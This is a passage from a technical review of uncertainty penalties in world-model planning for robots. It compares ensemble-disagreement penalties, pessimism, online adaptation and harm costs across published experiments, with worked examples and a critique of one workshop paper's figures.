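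PLDM was also the only one of the six methods that reliably succeeded in unseen mazes after training on five layouts. So a planner can sometimes generalize well without a penalty, though the researchers say it is unclear whether their findings apply to physical robots. The conference version of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* also evaluates navigation tasks.

### Newer uses of uncertainty

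*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement while a robot hand learns in the real world, not as a penalty in a planner. The system calculates a gate

g = sigmoid( (τ − u) / β )

where u is the disagreement about the next latent state, τ is a threshold and β controls how sharply the gate closes. With τ = 1 and β = 0.25, the gate is 0.88 at a disagreement of 0.5 and 0.12 at a disagreement of 1.5. It limits the world model's influence on the value network when the model is uncertain.

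This gate doesn't by itself discourage contact, because it changes how heavily the learner weights a prediction, not the robot's reward for an action. However, a separate training objective for the policy does include disagreement, along with a prediction of whether a human supervisor would intervene. That prediction could help the robot distinguish an uncertain but acceptable grasp from one that a person would stop.

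Video models that estimate their own uncertainty could remove the need to run several models. *ConfAL-WM* (2026), which uses confidence to guide the collection of training data for world models, cites *How confident are video models?* (2025) and *World models that know when they don't know* (2026). A planner could subtract the uncertainty estimate from a plan's score. For manipulation, the estimate would need to be high when a model predicts that an object moves without contact, and low for a well-practiced grasp. Good calibration averaged over all the pixels of a video wouldn't show that the estimate meets these requirements, because the task's success may depend on the few pixels around the fingers.

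### What hardware tests varied

The clearest real-robot test would change only λ and keep the model, data and planner fixed. The real-robot tests in the table differ in how close they come to this.

| Test | What differed between the systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2023, arm before practice | Penalty, value training and number of value networks | Success of 72%, 0% and 11%, against 50%, 0% and 0% |
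| Suh and colleagues, 2023, pushing a box | Density penalty | The predicted box kept its shape only with the penalty |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025, Jenga | Uncertainty in a safety filter | The tower fell less often under replayed commands |
| Li and colleagues, 2025, walking robots | Penalty weight during training | The middle of three weights worked best |
| Boyalakuntla and colleagues, 2026, fitting a wrench | Penalty, value training and policy training | 23 successes in 31 trials, against 19 in 31 |

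The two tests that compare success rates on an arm changed several components at once. The box-pushing test comes closest to a clean comparison for a planner, but its main evidence is about the model's predictions rather than the robot's success rate. The Jenga test isolates the use of uncertainty in a filter, which can override an action but doesn't weigh uncertainty against return as a penalty does.

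### Task success and familiar states

Zidan and colleagues list fragmented evaluation among the persistent problems of world-model research, and manipulation studies illustrate it. Feng and colleagues measured only task success or return, and Tian, Finn and Wu measured only task success in their test of the penalty. Three other studies with manipulation tests also checked the model's predictions. Suh and colleagues checked whether the predicted box kept its shape, Jing and Boularias compared predicted images with real outcomes, and Seo and colleagues measured model error along the robot's actual path. None of these results shows how often the robot entered unfamiliar states.

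Task success doesn't show whether a robot stayed in familiar states, because it may complete its task by an unfamiliar route or fail in a familiar place. The penalty used on Feng and colleagues' robot arm could also miss unfamiliar states, because the value networks may give similar estimates for a state that is absent from the recordings.

Researchers could measure familiarity from the logs of an ordinary experiment. For each state-action pair the robot carries out, they could calculate the distance to the nearest pair in the training data and count how often it exceeds the 95th percentile of the same distance for held-out recordings. Reporting this count separately for movement before and after contact would show whether the penalty keeps the robot in familiar states while it handles the object or only keeps it away from the object. The distance would have to be independent of the planner's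 penalty, since the planner may have found states where that penalty is too low.

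## What caution costs in task performance

An uncertainty penalty can lower an agent's return by making the planner reject uncertain plans that would have worked. It can also limit learning, because the agent never gathers data on the states it avoids and they stay uncertain. The agent may also need extra models to estimate the uncertainty, and running them at every decision adds computing time.

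### Return lost on plans that would have worked

Suppose a delivery robot has a familiar route worth 6. An unfamiliar route is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its average value is 9 and its standard deviation is 3. A planner that uses a lower confidence bound scores the unfamiliar route at 9 − 3λ, so it chooses the familiar one when λ exceeds 1. The robot then earns 3 less per trip on average, because it gives up 4 in nine cases out of ten to avoid losing 6 in the tenth. Worst-case planning would choose the familiar route even if the chance of failure were one in a million, as long as its set of models included the failure.

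A real planner has to estimate these numbers from its ensemble. Suppose it has five models, and each independently predicts 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

| Models that predict 0 | Chance of this | Mean | Standard deviation | When the planner takes the familiar route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 10 | 0 | Never |
| One | 33% | 8 | 4 | If λ is above 0.5 |
| Two | 7% | 6 | 4.9 | If λ is above 0 |
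| Three or more | 1% | 4 or less | 4.9 or less | Always |

With any λ above 0.5, this planner takes the familiar route 41% of the time. Raising λ further changes nothing, because the models agree in the other 59% of cases, leaving nothing to penalize. The penalty therefore lowers the robot's return in some cases and gives it no protection in the rest.

### A penalty added only at deployment

*Dream-MPC* reports a direct test of how a deployment-time penalty affects performance. The researchers added the penalty only when the agents acted, not during training. They tested TD-MPC2 and BMPC, a descendant of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy to imitate its own planner. Both planners search with MPPI. The researchers used the penalty that Hansen and colleagues had tried for TD-MPC2, which multiplies the mean of the value estimates by their standard deviation, and kept the coefficient of 0.01 that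 had worked best there. The table gives averages over eight tasks in each set, with three training runs per task.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (return) | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World robot arm (success) | 67% | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| HumanoidBench (return) | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty hurts TD-MPC2 significantly, especially on high-dimensional problems. But almost all of the loss on HumanoidBench comes from one task, Reach, in which a humanoid has to move its left hand to a random point. TD-MPC2's return on Reach fell from 5,037 to 399, and BMPC's from 4,125 to 2,279. On the other seven tasks, TD-MPC2's average fell only from 150 to 133, while BMPC's rose from 289 to 370. The penalty also made little difference on the dog and humanoid tasks in the DeepMind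 Control Suite, although they have 24 to 38 action dimensions.

The formula itself may explain the collapse on Reach. The planner subtracts the penalty four times per plan. If the value estimate V and the disagreement σ stay about the same along the plan, and the rewards within the plan are small compared with V, the score is roughly

V − 4 × 0.01 × V × σ = V × (1 − 0.04σ)

When σ exceeds 25, the bracket is negative, and the planner prefers plans with lower values. At σ = 30, a plan worth 600 scores −120 and a plan worth 300 scores −60. Such large disagreements are much more likely on Reach, where returns are in the thousands, than on the other tasks, where they are in the hundreds or lower. TD-MPC2's policy scored 1,558 on Reach without any planning, so searching with the penalty was worse than not searching. Too much caution alone might also hurt performance, but a preference for low values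 would explain the result better. If so, the result is evidence about this formula more than about caution in general.

The Meta-World differences are too small to interpret. In each training run, the agent either succeeded at a task or failed, so BMPC gained two successes out of 24 and TD-MPC2 lost one.

The paper's own planner, which takes five plans suggested by the policy and improves each with one gradient step, was less sensitive to the penalty. With BMPC's models, removing the penalty changed the planner's return from 4,348 to 4,239 on Reach and from 531 to 524 on a humanoid running task, both within the variation between runs. The penalty has little effect on which plan is chosen because all five stay close to the policy's suggestions, whereas MPPI draws 512 sequences in each of at least six rounds.

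### Why agents that keep learning gain less

An agent that learns online can correct an overrated plan by trying it, so it needs a penalty less than an agent with fixed data does. Evers and colleagues tested a penalty in both situations within one agent. Their agent plans when it acts. It also returns to stored states, plans again from them and trains its policy to imitate the new plans. It never executes these new plans and so collects no data for checking whether they were overrated, which makes this part of the training resemble learning from fixed data.

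In one study, penalizing uncertainty in unexecuted plans helped on tasks that can end early. Also applying the penalty when the agent acted brought no further improvement on four HumanoidBench tasks.

The acting planner already had some protection against model errors because it averaged the returns predicted by four dynamics models and two value networks. Evers and colleagues separately searched for plans using one dynamics model and one value network. This search predicted large gains over the policy's own actions, but the plans often did worse than those actions in the simulator. Averaging over the ensemble made the predicted gains smaller and more accurate. The penalty test therefore shows that a penalty added little to averaging, but not that the planner would have done well with a single model.

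The loss from caution can also grow with the number of decisions. Suppose the delivery robot will make 100 trips and the unfamiliar route has the same value every time. A robot that always takes the familiar route earns 600 and learns nothing about the other route. A robot that tries the unfamiliar route once and then keeps to the better one earns 1,000 if the unfamiliar route works and 594 if it doesn't, or about 959 on average. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated robots, where a large penalty weight sometimes slowed learning during practice.

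A penalty can still help an agent that learns online. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' humanoid did much worse without one, and *Dream-MPC* reports that the penalty mattered more when its planner also chose actions during training. An agent can correct its model by trying an overrated plan, but only if it collects enough data about that plan. A search over thousands of plans may also find new errors faster than the agent can correct them.

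### Computing time

A penalty based on value estimates adds almost no computation to TD-MPC2, because the planner already has five value networks, which contain about 59% of its parameters. A penalty based on disagreement about the next state needs several dynamics models, all run on every candidate sequence. TD-MPC2 simulates 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, or 9,216 steps per decision. Five dynamics models would raise this to 46,080. The planner in *Dream-MPC* simulates 15 steps per decision, which five models would raise to 75.

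The number of simulated steps does not predict the delay well, because a graphics processor can simulate many plans at once. On a simple balancing task, the 15-step planner took 18 milliseconds per decision and BMPC's MPPI planner took 19. Extra models may therefore add little delay if the processor has spare capacity, but a robot with a small onboard computer may not have any.

Evers and colleagues offset the extra computation from using four dynamics models by searching less. Planning again from stored states took up most of the training time, so they cut the number of sequences used in that step from 512 to 64. Training then took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions, compared with 45 for BMPC, which has one dynamics model. The smaller search slightly improved performance on HumanoidBench and slightly reduced it on the control suite.

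### The Bayesian case against pessimism

In *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) reject the penalty even for agents that start from fixed data. They argue that such data are usually consistent with several possible worlds, so the best policy depends on everything the agent has observed since deployment, not just its current state. A pessimistic policy that ignores these observations must commit in advance to behavior that is acceptable in all of those worlds.

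For a single trip, the delivery robot should take the unfamiliar route only if its chance of success is above 60%. Over 100 trips, the route is worth trying if the chance is above 1.5%, because the robot can return to the familiar route after a failure. It then loses 6 only once, whereas a success gains 4 on every trip. A planner that scores one trip at a time leaves out the value of learning whether the unfamiliar route works, even if it has no uncertainty penalty.

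Ni and colleagues developed this idea in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They train a policy to maximize its average return across an ensemble of plausible world models, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy takes the agent's history as input, so its actions can change as evidence accumulates. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, this approach did well on low-quality data, where pessimism failed. On D4RL and NeoRL, another benchmark for learning from recorded data, it generally matched or beat leading pessimistic methods.

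Pessimism favors actions that appear often in the data, so its effect on performance depends on how good those actions are. Suppose the data contain 1,000 uses of an action with a reward of 0.2 and only two uses of each of nine other actions, whose rewards could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lower confidence bounds for those nine are close to 0, so a pessimistic agent keeps choosing the action with a reward of 0.2. An agent that tries the others will probably find a better one within a few attempts. If the data came from an expert and the common action had a reward of 0.9, trying the others would gain little.

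The main objection is that an agent can adapt only if it survives its mistakes. If a failure on the unfamiliar route destroyed the robot, the required chance of success would return to 60%, however many trips remained. If the failure also did more than 3,000 worth of damage, the robot should keep to the familiar route for all 100 trips, even with a 90% chance of success. Benchmarks like D4RL leave out this risk because a simulated robot that falls over starts a new episode. Their results support adaptation for agents that can recover from errors, but provide little evidence about a machine that could injure someone on its first attempt.

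### Seeking uncertainty instead

*COPlanner* applies a penalty and a bonus at different stages. Its policy proposes several possible actions. For each, the planner uses the learned models to simulate a few further steps, then adds up the predicted rewards and the ensemble's disagreement about the next state:

score = predicted rewards + α × total disagreement

When the agent generates simulated experience to train its policy, α is negative, so the training data come mostly from places where the models agree. When the agent acts in the real environment, α is positive. Suppose action A has a predicted return of 8 and a disagreement of 1, while action B has a predicted return of 7 and a disagreement of 3. With α = −1, A scores 7 and B scores 4. With α = +1, A scores 9 and B scores 10, so the agent tries B and trains its models on the outcome.

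The bonus doesn't send the agent to every unfamiliar place, because predicted reward still counts. The robot, for example, has little reason to learn all the ways it can fall over. *COPlanner* reports that adding the method to existing algorithms nearly doubled how fast they learned from real experience. Performance rose by between 9.6% and 32.8% across three sets of simulated tasks. These figures combine the effects of the penalty and the bonus, so they don't show what either would achieve alone.

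*EpicWorldModel* also uses an uncertainty bonus, but to find something the agent can't yet see. In one of its examples, a robot has to reach a refrigerator outside its field of view. A model that makes a single prediction may place the refrigerator where it stood in the training data. The paper's model instead generates several possible views, which vary most where the robot has not looked. The planner adds a bonus for that variation, so the robot turns to look there. Penalizing the variation would discourage it from looking. On tasks where part of the scene is hidden, the paper reports success rates up to 22% higher than an earlier latent world model's.

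Like the drone planner of Zhu and colleagues, such a planner could still penalize disagreement between separately trained models.

### Updating the model during the task

A planner can also reduce the need for a penalty by correcting its model as it goes. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, do this with latent world models that plan toward a goal image:

1. The planner finds a sequence of actions and executes the first few.
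2. The encoder turns the new camera image into a latent state, and the system measures how far the model's prediction was from it.
3. One gradient step adjusts the last layers of the encoder and the model to reduce this error on the five most recent transitions.
4. The planner plans again with the adjusted model.

The model returns to its original parameters at the start of each task. In a test with pretrained models, the adjustment added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

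In one experiment, a simulated agent pushed blocks of various shapes to target positions. Its model had been trained on four shapes, and adaptation nearly doubled the agent's success rate on three new ones. Adaptation also made up for scarce data. With a model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape, the agent succeeded with that shape in 28% of attempts without adaptation and 61% with it. With a model trained on 16,000 recordings but not adapted, it succeeded in 44%.

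In mazes with new layouts, adapting the last layer of the prediction network raised the success of gradient-based planning from 53% to 66%, and adapting the first layer instead raised it to 79%. A designer might not know in advance which layer to adapt. Adaptation helped less when the blocks changed color, probably because the model used color to tell them from a fixed marker. Wang and colleagues note that small adjustments may not be enough when a new environment requires features that the model never learned.

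The method learns from an error only after the agent has acted on it, so it can't prevent the first mistake. In these tests, a bad push usually used up one of 20 rounds of planning. A penalty can discourage the first mistake before the agent makes it, provided the ensemble's predictions differ for that action.

### Optimism in the model update

The adapted model learns only from the actions the agent takes, so it may stay wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) addresses this by making the update optimistic. Besides reducing the prediction error, each update shifts the model toward predicting that the planner's candidate plans end closer to the goal. If a wrong optimistic prediction leads the agent to try a plan, the next update uses the result.

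The table gives success rates after up to 30 rounds of planning, with the encoder left unchanged.

| Test | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | Optimistic update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, degraded images | 48% | 58% | 74% |
| Pushing a recolored block, marker or pusher | 38% | 41% | 55% |
| Pushing new shapes | 35% | 55% | 58% |
| Reaching with an arm, degraded images | 53% | 60% | 71% |
| Maze with changed mass or damping | 86% | 88% | 89% |
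| Moving between two rooms, degraded images | 61% | 58% | 57% |

Across eight settings, the optimistic update raised success by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA. Both methods reduced success on the two-room task, and Mete and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the results depend on the task.

They also reversed the optimistic term, so that each update made the candidate plans look worse. In a block-pushing test, success fell to 33%, compared with 45% for AdaJEPA and 76% for the optimistic update. In a reaching test, the figures were 61%, 71% and 75%. Success fell in both tests even though the pessimistic term was only a tenth as strong as the optimistic one. However, the pessimistic term lowers the model's forecast for every candidate, including those the model predicts well. An uncertainty penalty lowers the score only where predictions are uncertain,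 so these results are evidence against pessimistic model updates but not against penalties in the planner.

Optimism deliberately makes the agent more likely to choose overrated plans, which uncertainty penalties are meant to prevent. It worked in these tests because the agent could fail, update its model and try again within the same task. The extra computation took about 20 milliseconds per round for two of the three world models. For DINO-WM, the largest, it increased the time per round from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds.

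In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) adapt the policy instead of the world model. Before each action, their agent simulates what its policy would do from the current state and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the predicted return. They report consistent gains on D4RL over strong methods that learn from fixed data, but each step requires a lot of computation, which they reduce with a faster model. Because the world model stays fixed, the adjustments can exploit its errors throughout a task.

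## When familiar states are dangerous

An uncertainty penalty keeps an agent in states where its model is sure what will happen, and some designers expect this to keep it safe as well. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, added such a penalty to CEM. Their agent stayed in high-confidence areas "without the requirement of explicit constraints", though it earned less reward. Staying in such areas makes an agent safe only if three things are true:

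1. The model's predictions are accurate where it is confident.
2. Accurate predictions contain the information that reveals harm.
3. The planner's objective counts that harm.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

World models trained mostly on successful robot recordings can predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip. They then executed the altered actions to see which failed. On one group of tasks, a released model gave about 80% of 484 verified failures a success value above 0.5, and it ranked successes above failures no better than chance. Each attempt matched a successful demonstration up to the alteration, so the failures began in familiar states.

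Retraining on the altered attempts, labeled with their real outcomes, reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% in four repetitions. In the main repetition, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Xu and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so a disagreement penalty might have caught some of these errors.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, measured disagreement among five networks that predicted the next latent state in the type of model used by the Dreamer family of agents. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, its predictions drifted toward familiar ones, and disagreement fell even though the predicted body positions were still wrong. An ordinary ensemble that directly predicted joint positions and speeds became unstable instead, and its uncertainty rose with its error. Berger and colleagues describe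 the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

A planner using such a latent model might penalize the first few steps of a plan and then treat the rest as safe, because the model wrongly predicts that the agent will go back to familiar states. If those states have high rewards, the model will also overestimate the plan's return.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports more optimistic results from tests of a 350-million-parameter Dreamer 4 model. Errors were concentrated where data were scarce, and signals available at runtime could predict them. These results are compatible with those of Berger and colleagues, who also found disagreement informative about single steps, though it failed as a measure of the error that builds up over a long rollout.

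### Accurate predictions that miss the danger

A world model can predict everything its sensors record and still lack information needed for safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a world model trained only on color images, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

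Disagreement between models may not reveal this kind of gap. Several models trained on the same color images could agree about every future image even if none of them represented temperature. Kim and colleagues got better results by training a model to predict thermal images from color ones. After training, the robot needed only its color camera, and the filter had it lift the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary.

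A model can also lose important information during a rollout. In a grid world from *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026), the agent had to remember a cue about its goal. The error in predicted observations stayed below 0.01 for 20 imagined steps. But over the same steps, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the goal from the latent state fell from 95% to 42%, and the planner's wrong final choices rose from 5% to 55%.

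An error in one important variable can be just as harmful. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to a variable that indicated which of two goals was active. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, and the model's total prediction error did not reveal the problem.

### Objectives that omit the harm

Suppose a warehouse robot's recordings include 10,000 crossings of a busy junction, 2,000 of which ended in a collision. Every model in its ensemble correctly predicts a 20% chance of collision there, so disagreement is close to zero. If the planner's objective rewards fast delivery and penalizes only disagreement, it may send the robot through the junction on every trip. Increasing the disagreement penalty makes this more likely, because the quieter routes have fewer recordings and therefore more disagreement.

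Familiarity is a good proxy for safety only if the agent that recorded the data mostly behaved safely. This may be why ensemble variance helped predict crashes in Filos and colleagues' driving tests, where the recordings came from a competent autopilot.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, tested planners in a simulated maze where an agent had to cross one of three bridges over lava. Random gusts of wind blew across the shortest bridge. The model had trained on data from the whole maze, so this danger was familiar. A planner that minimized the average predicted cost, as PETS does, reached the goal in 58% of runs. Penalizing predicted randomness raised the success rate to as much as 96%, but a very large penalty weight made the agent move slowly.

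A penalty on epistemic uncertainty would have done little on that bridge, because the agent had already explored it. The penalty on randomness worked because the random event was dangerous, unlike the waiting car's turn in the earlier driving example.

A more direct remedy is to penalize unsafe states in the objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large this penalty must be to guarantee safety, assuming, among other things, that the model is sufficiently accurate.

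### A robot among moving obstacles

Zhaohui Wang compared an uncertainty penalty with several measures of danger in *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper from July 2026. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-meter square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed them by lidar, which measured distances in 32 directions. The planner drew 50 action sequences, simulated each for ten steps and chose the one with the lowest cost:

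cost = final distance to the goal + small cost of effort + λ × risk term

Wang varied only the risk term and its weight, keeping the model, planner and 200 episodes the same in every condition. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the next state | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 |
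| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26 | 4 | 1 |

Wang attributes this to uncertainty and collision risk peaking in different places. The models disagree most in open areas with little data, but collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. A robot that avoids disagreement therefore chooses narrow gaps, where the models agree more, over open space. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108.

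### Checking the paper's claims

The fall from 52 collisions to 2 with the distance penalty is far too large to be chance. But according to the appendix, the planner's cost has no collision term when λ is 0, so the original planner didn't account for obstacles. Adding almost any information about them should help. The distance penalty used the obstacles' observed positions, and the collision predictor was trained on recorded collisions, while the disagreement penalty had no direct measure of danger. Wang doesn't report how often the robot reached its goal under each penalty, so some of the improvement may come from the robot stopping short of its goal.

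The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain. It amounts to 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, and Wang reports no significance test for it. If the two sets of episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. A paired test could be more sensitive, but it would need per-episode results, which the paper doesn't include.

The 26% starting point is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Without a risk term, its four world models had collision rates of 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. The three-member ensemble had the 38% rate, which is higher than the 34% reported with a penalty. Wang doesn't identify the model used in the comparison of risk terms.

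The correlations don't explain the rise in collisions well either. The overall correlation is positive, so disagreement was slightly higher near obstacles, and penalizing it should push the robot slightly away from them. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang attributes the extra collisions to the negative correlation, but it is very small.

A simpler explanation for the weak correlation may be that the ensemble had no information about the obstacles. According to the appendix, each member takes only the robot's own position, heading, speeds and action as input. The collision predictor has the same inputs, and the obstacles were placed randomly in each episode, yet Wang reports that the predictor ranked collision states above safe ones 97% of the time. Either the appendix leaves out an input or the predictor's accuracy has some other source.

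Several smaller claims don't match the details:

- Wang describes the fall from 26% to 14% as an order of magnitude, but it is slightly less than half.
- The 200 training episodes supposedly contain 57,000 steps, but at the stated limit of 200 steps each they could contain at most 40,000.
- Wang limits the conclusion to partly observed settings with abrupt costs, and claims that removing the lidar-only sensing, the sharp collision penalty or the moving obstacles eliminates the problem. The appendix section cited for this has no such test.

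The robustness checks in that appendix section test whether more accurate models lead to better planning, but Wang tried the disagreement penalty in only one environment. Searching 50 candidates also gives a planner fewer chances to exploit model errors than searching thousands. The experiment is good evidence that penalizing disagreement can't replace penalizing collisions, but weak evidence that it causes collisions.

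### Combining a harm cost with an uncertainty penalty

Defenders of uncertainty penalties can reply that the penalty was never meant to represent harm. Its purpose is to stop the planner from trusting predictions that are too optimistic, including predictions of safety. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put this formally by keeping reward and harm separate. Their planner maximizes predicted reward subject to

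expected total of (harm cost + κ × uncertainty) ≤ limit

If κ × uncertainty is large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors, any policy that meets this limit in the model also meets the limit on harm in reality. The proof adapts MOPO's argument about return so that it applies to harm.

Like MOPO's, its theoretical penalty is too large to use. With 100 states, four actions and 95% confidence, the formula still gives an uncertainty of about 0.11 after 10,000 visits to every state-action pair. In practice, Ma and colleagues adjust κ after each real episode according to how far the harm was above or below the limit. An agent limited to offline data can't make this adjustment.

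The warehouse robot shows why a planner might need both terms. Suppose the robot can also take a detour with few recordings or an unrecorded path through a loading bay. Four of its five models predict no chance of collision in the loading bay, and the fifth predicts a 25% chance.

| | Junction | Detour | Loading bay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return before collision costs | 10 | 9 | 11 | Loading bay |
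| Mean collision probability | 20% | 2% | 5% | – |
| Disagreement about that probability | 0 | 1% | 10% | – |
| Return − 50 × disagreement | 10 | 8.5 | 6 | Junction |
| Return − 50 × collision probability | 0 | 8 | 8.5 | Loading bay |
| Return − 50 × (probability + disagreement) | 0 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Detour |

The planner favors the detour only when it penalizes both disagreement and predicted collisions. With only the disagreement penalty, it sends the robot to the junction where a crash is most likely, and with only the collision penalty, it chooses the loading bay, where the collision prediction is least reliable.

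The evidence for combining the two is favorable but limited. Ma and colleagues report fewer unsafe episodes with their full method than with versions missing some of its parts. Vlastelica and colleagues compared two planners on a simulated robot running under a low ceiling, with the same cost for violations. The planner that used the spread of predictions to estimate the chance of a violation broke the height limit far less often than the one that averaged predicted costs. That spread included both randomness and model uncertainty, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

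Seo and colleagues' block-pulling test isolates model uncertainty better. In it, a filter for visible failures prevented more failures when it also accounted for uncertainty, but there were more timeouts. *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also uses a filter that avoids both failures and uncertain regions. It reports about a hundredth as many failures as leading methods on two simulated tasks, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty term. MUARL sets separate limits on safety cost and uncertainty, and its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty either. Wang's experiment had no condition that combined disagreement with a measure of danger.

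Keeping harm separate also lets an agent treat uncertainty differently in each part of its objective. *ActSafe* (2024) uses a set of plausible models to find policies that keep the safety cost within its limit. It then chooses among those policies to seek out uncertain states. Under its assumptions, the limit holds in every episode with high probability. The agent can therefore improve its model without treating every unfamiliar state as dangerous.

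Whether the harm cost or the uncertainty penalty matters more depends on what the data contain. A collision predictor can learn from the 2,000 crashes at the warehouse junction, so the harm cost would matter more there. In Seo and colleagues' Jenga task, by contrast, the training data lack most of the ways the tower can fall, so a failure classifier may not recognize a new kind of collapse, and the planner would then have to rely on uncertainty to avoid it.

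Kahn and colleagues combined the two by measuring how much a robot's models disagreed about whether it would collide. A robot using this measure wouldn't avoid an open area just because its models disagreed about exactly where it would stop, as long as they all predicted no collision.
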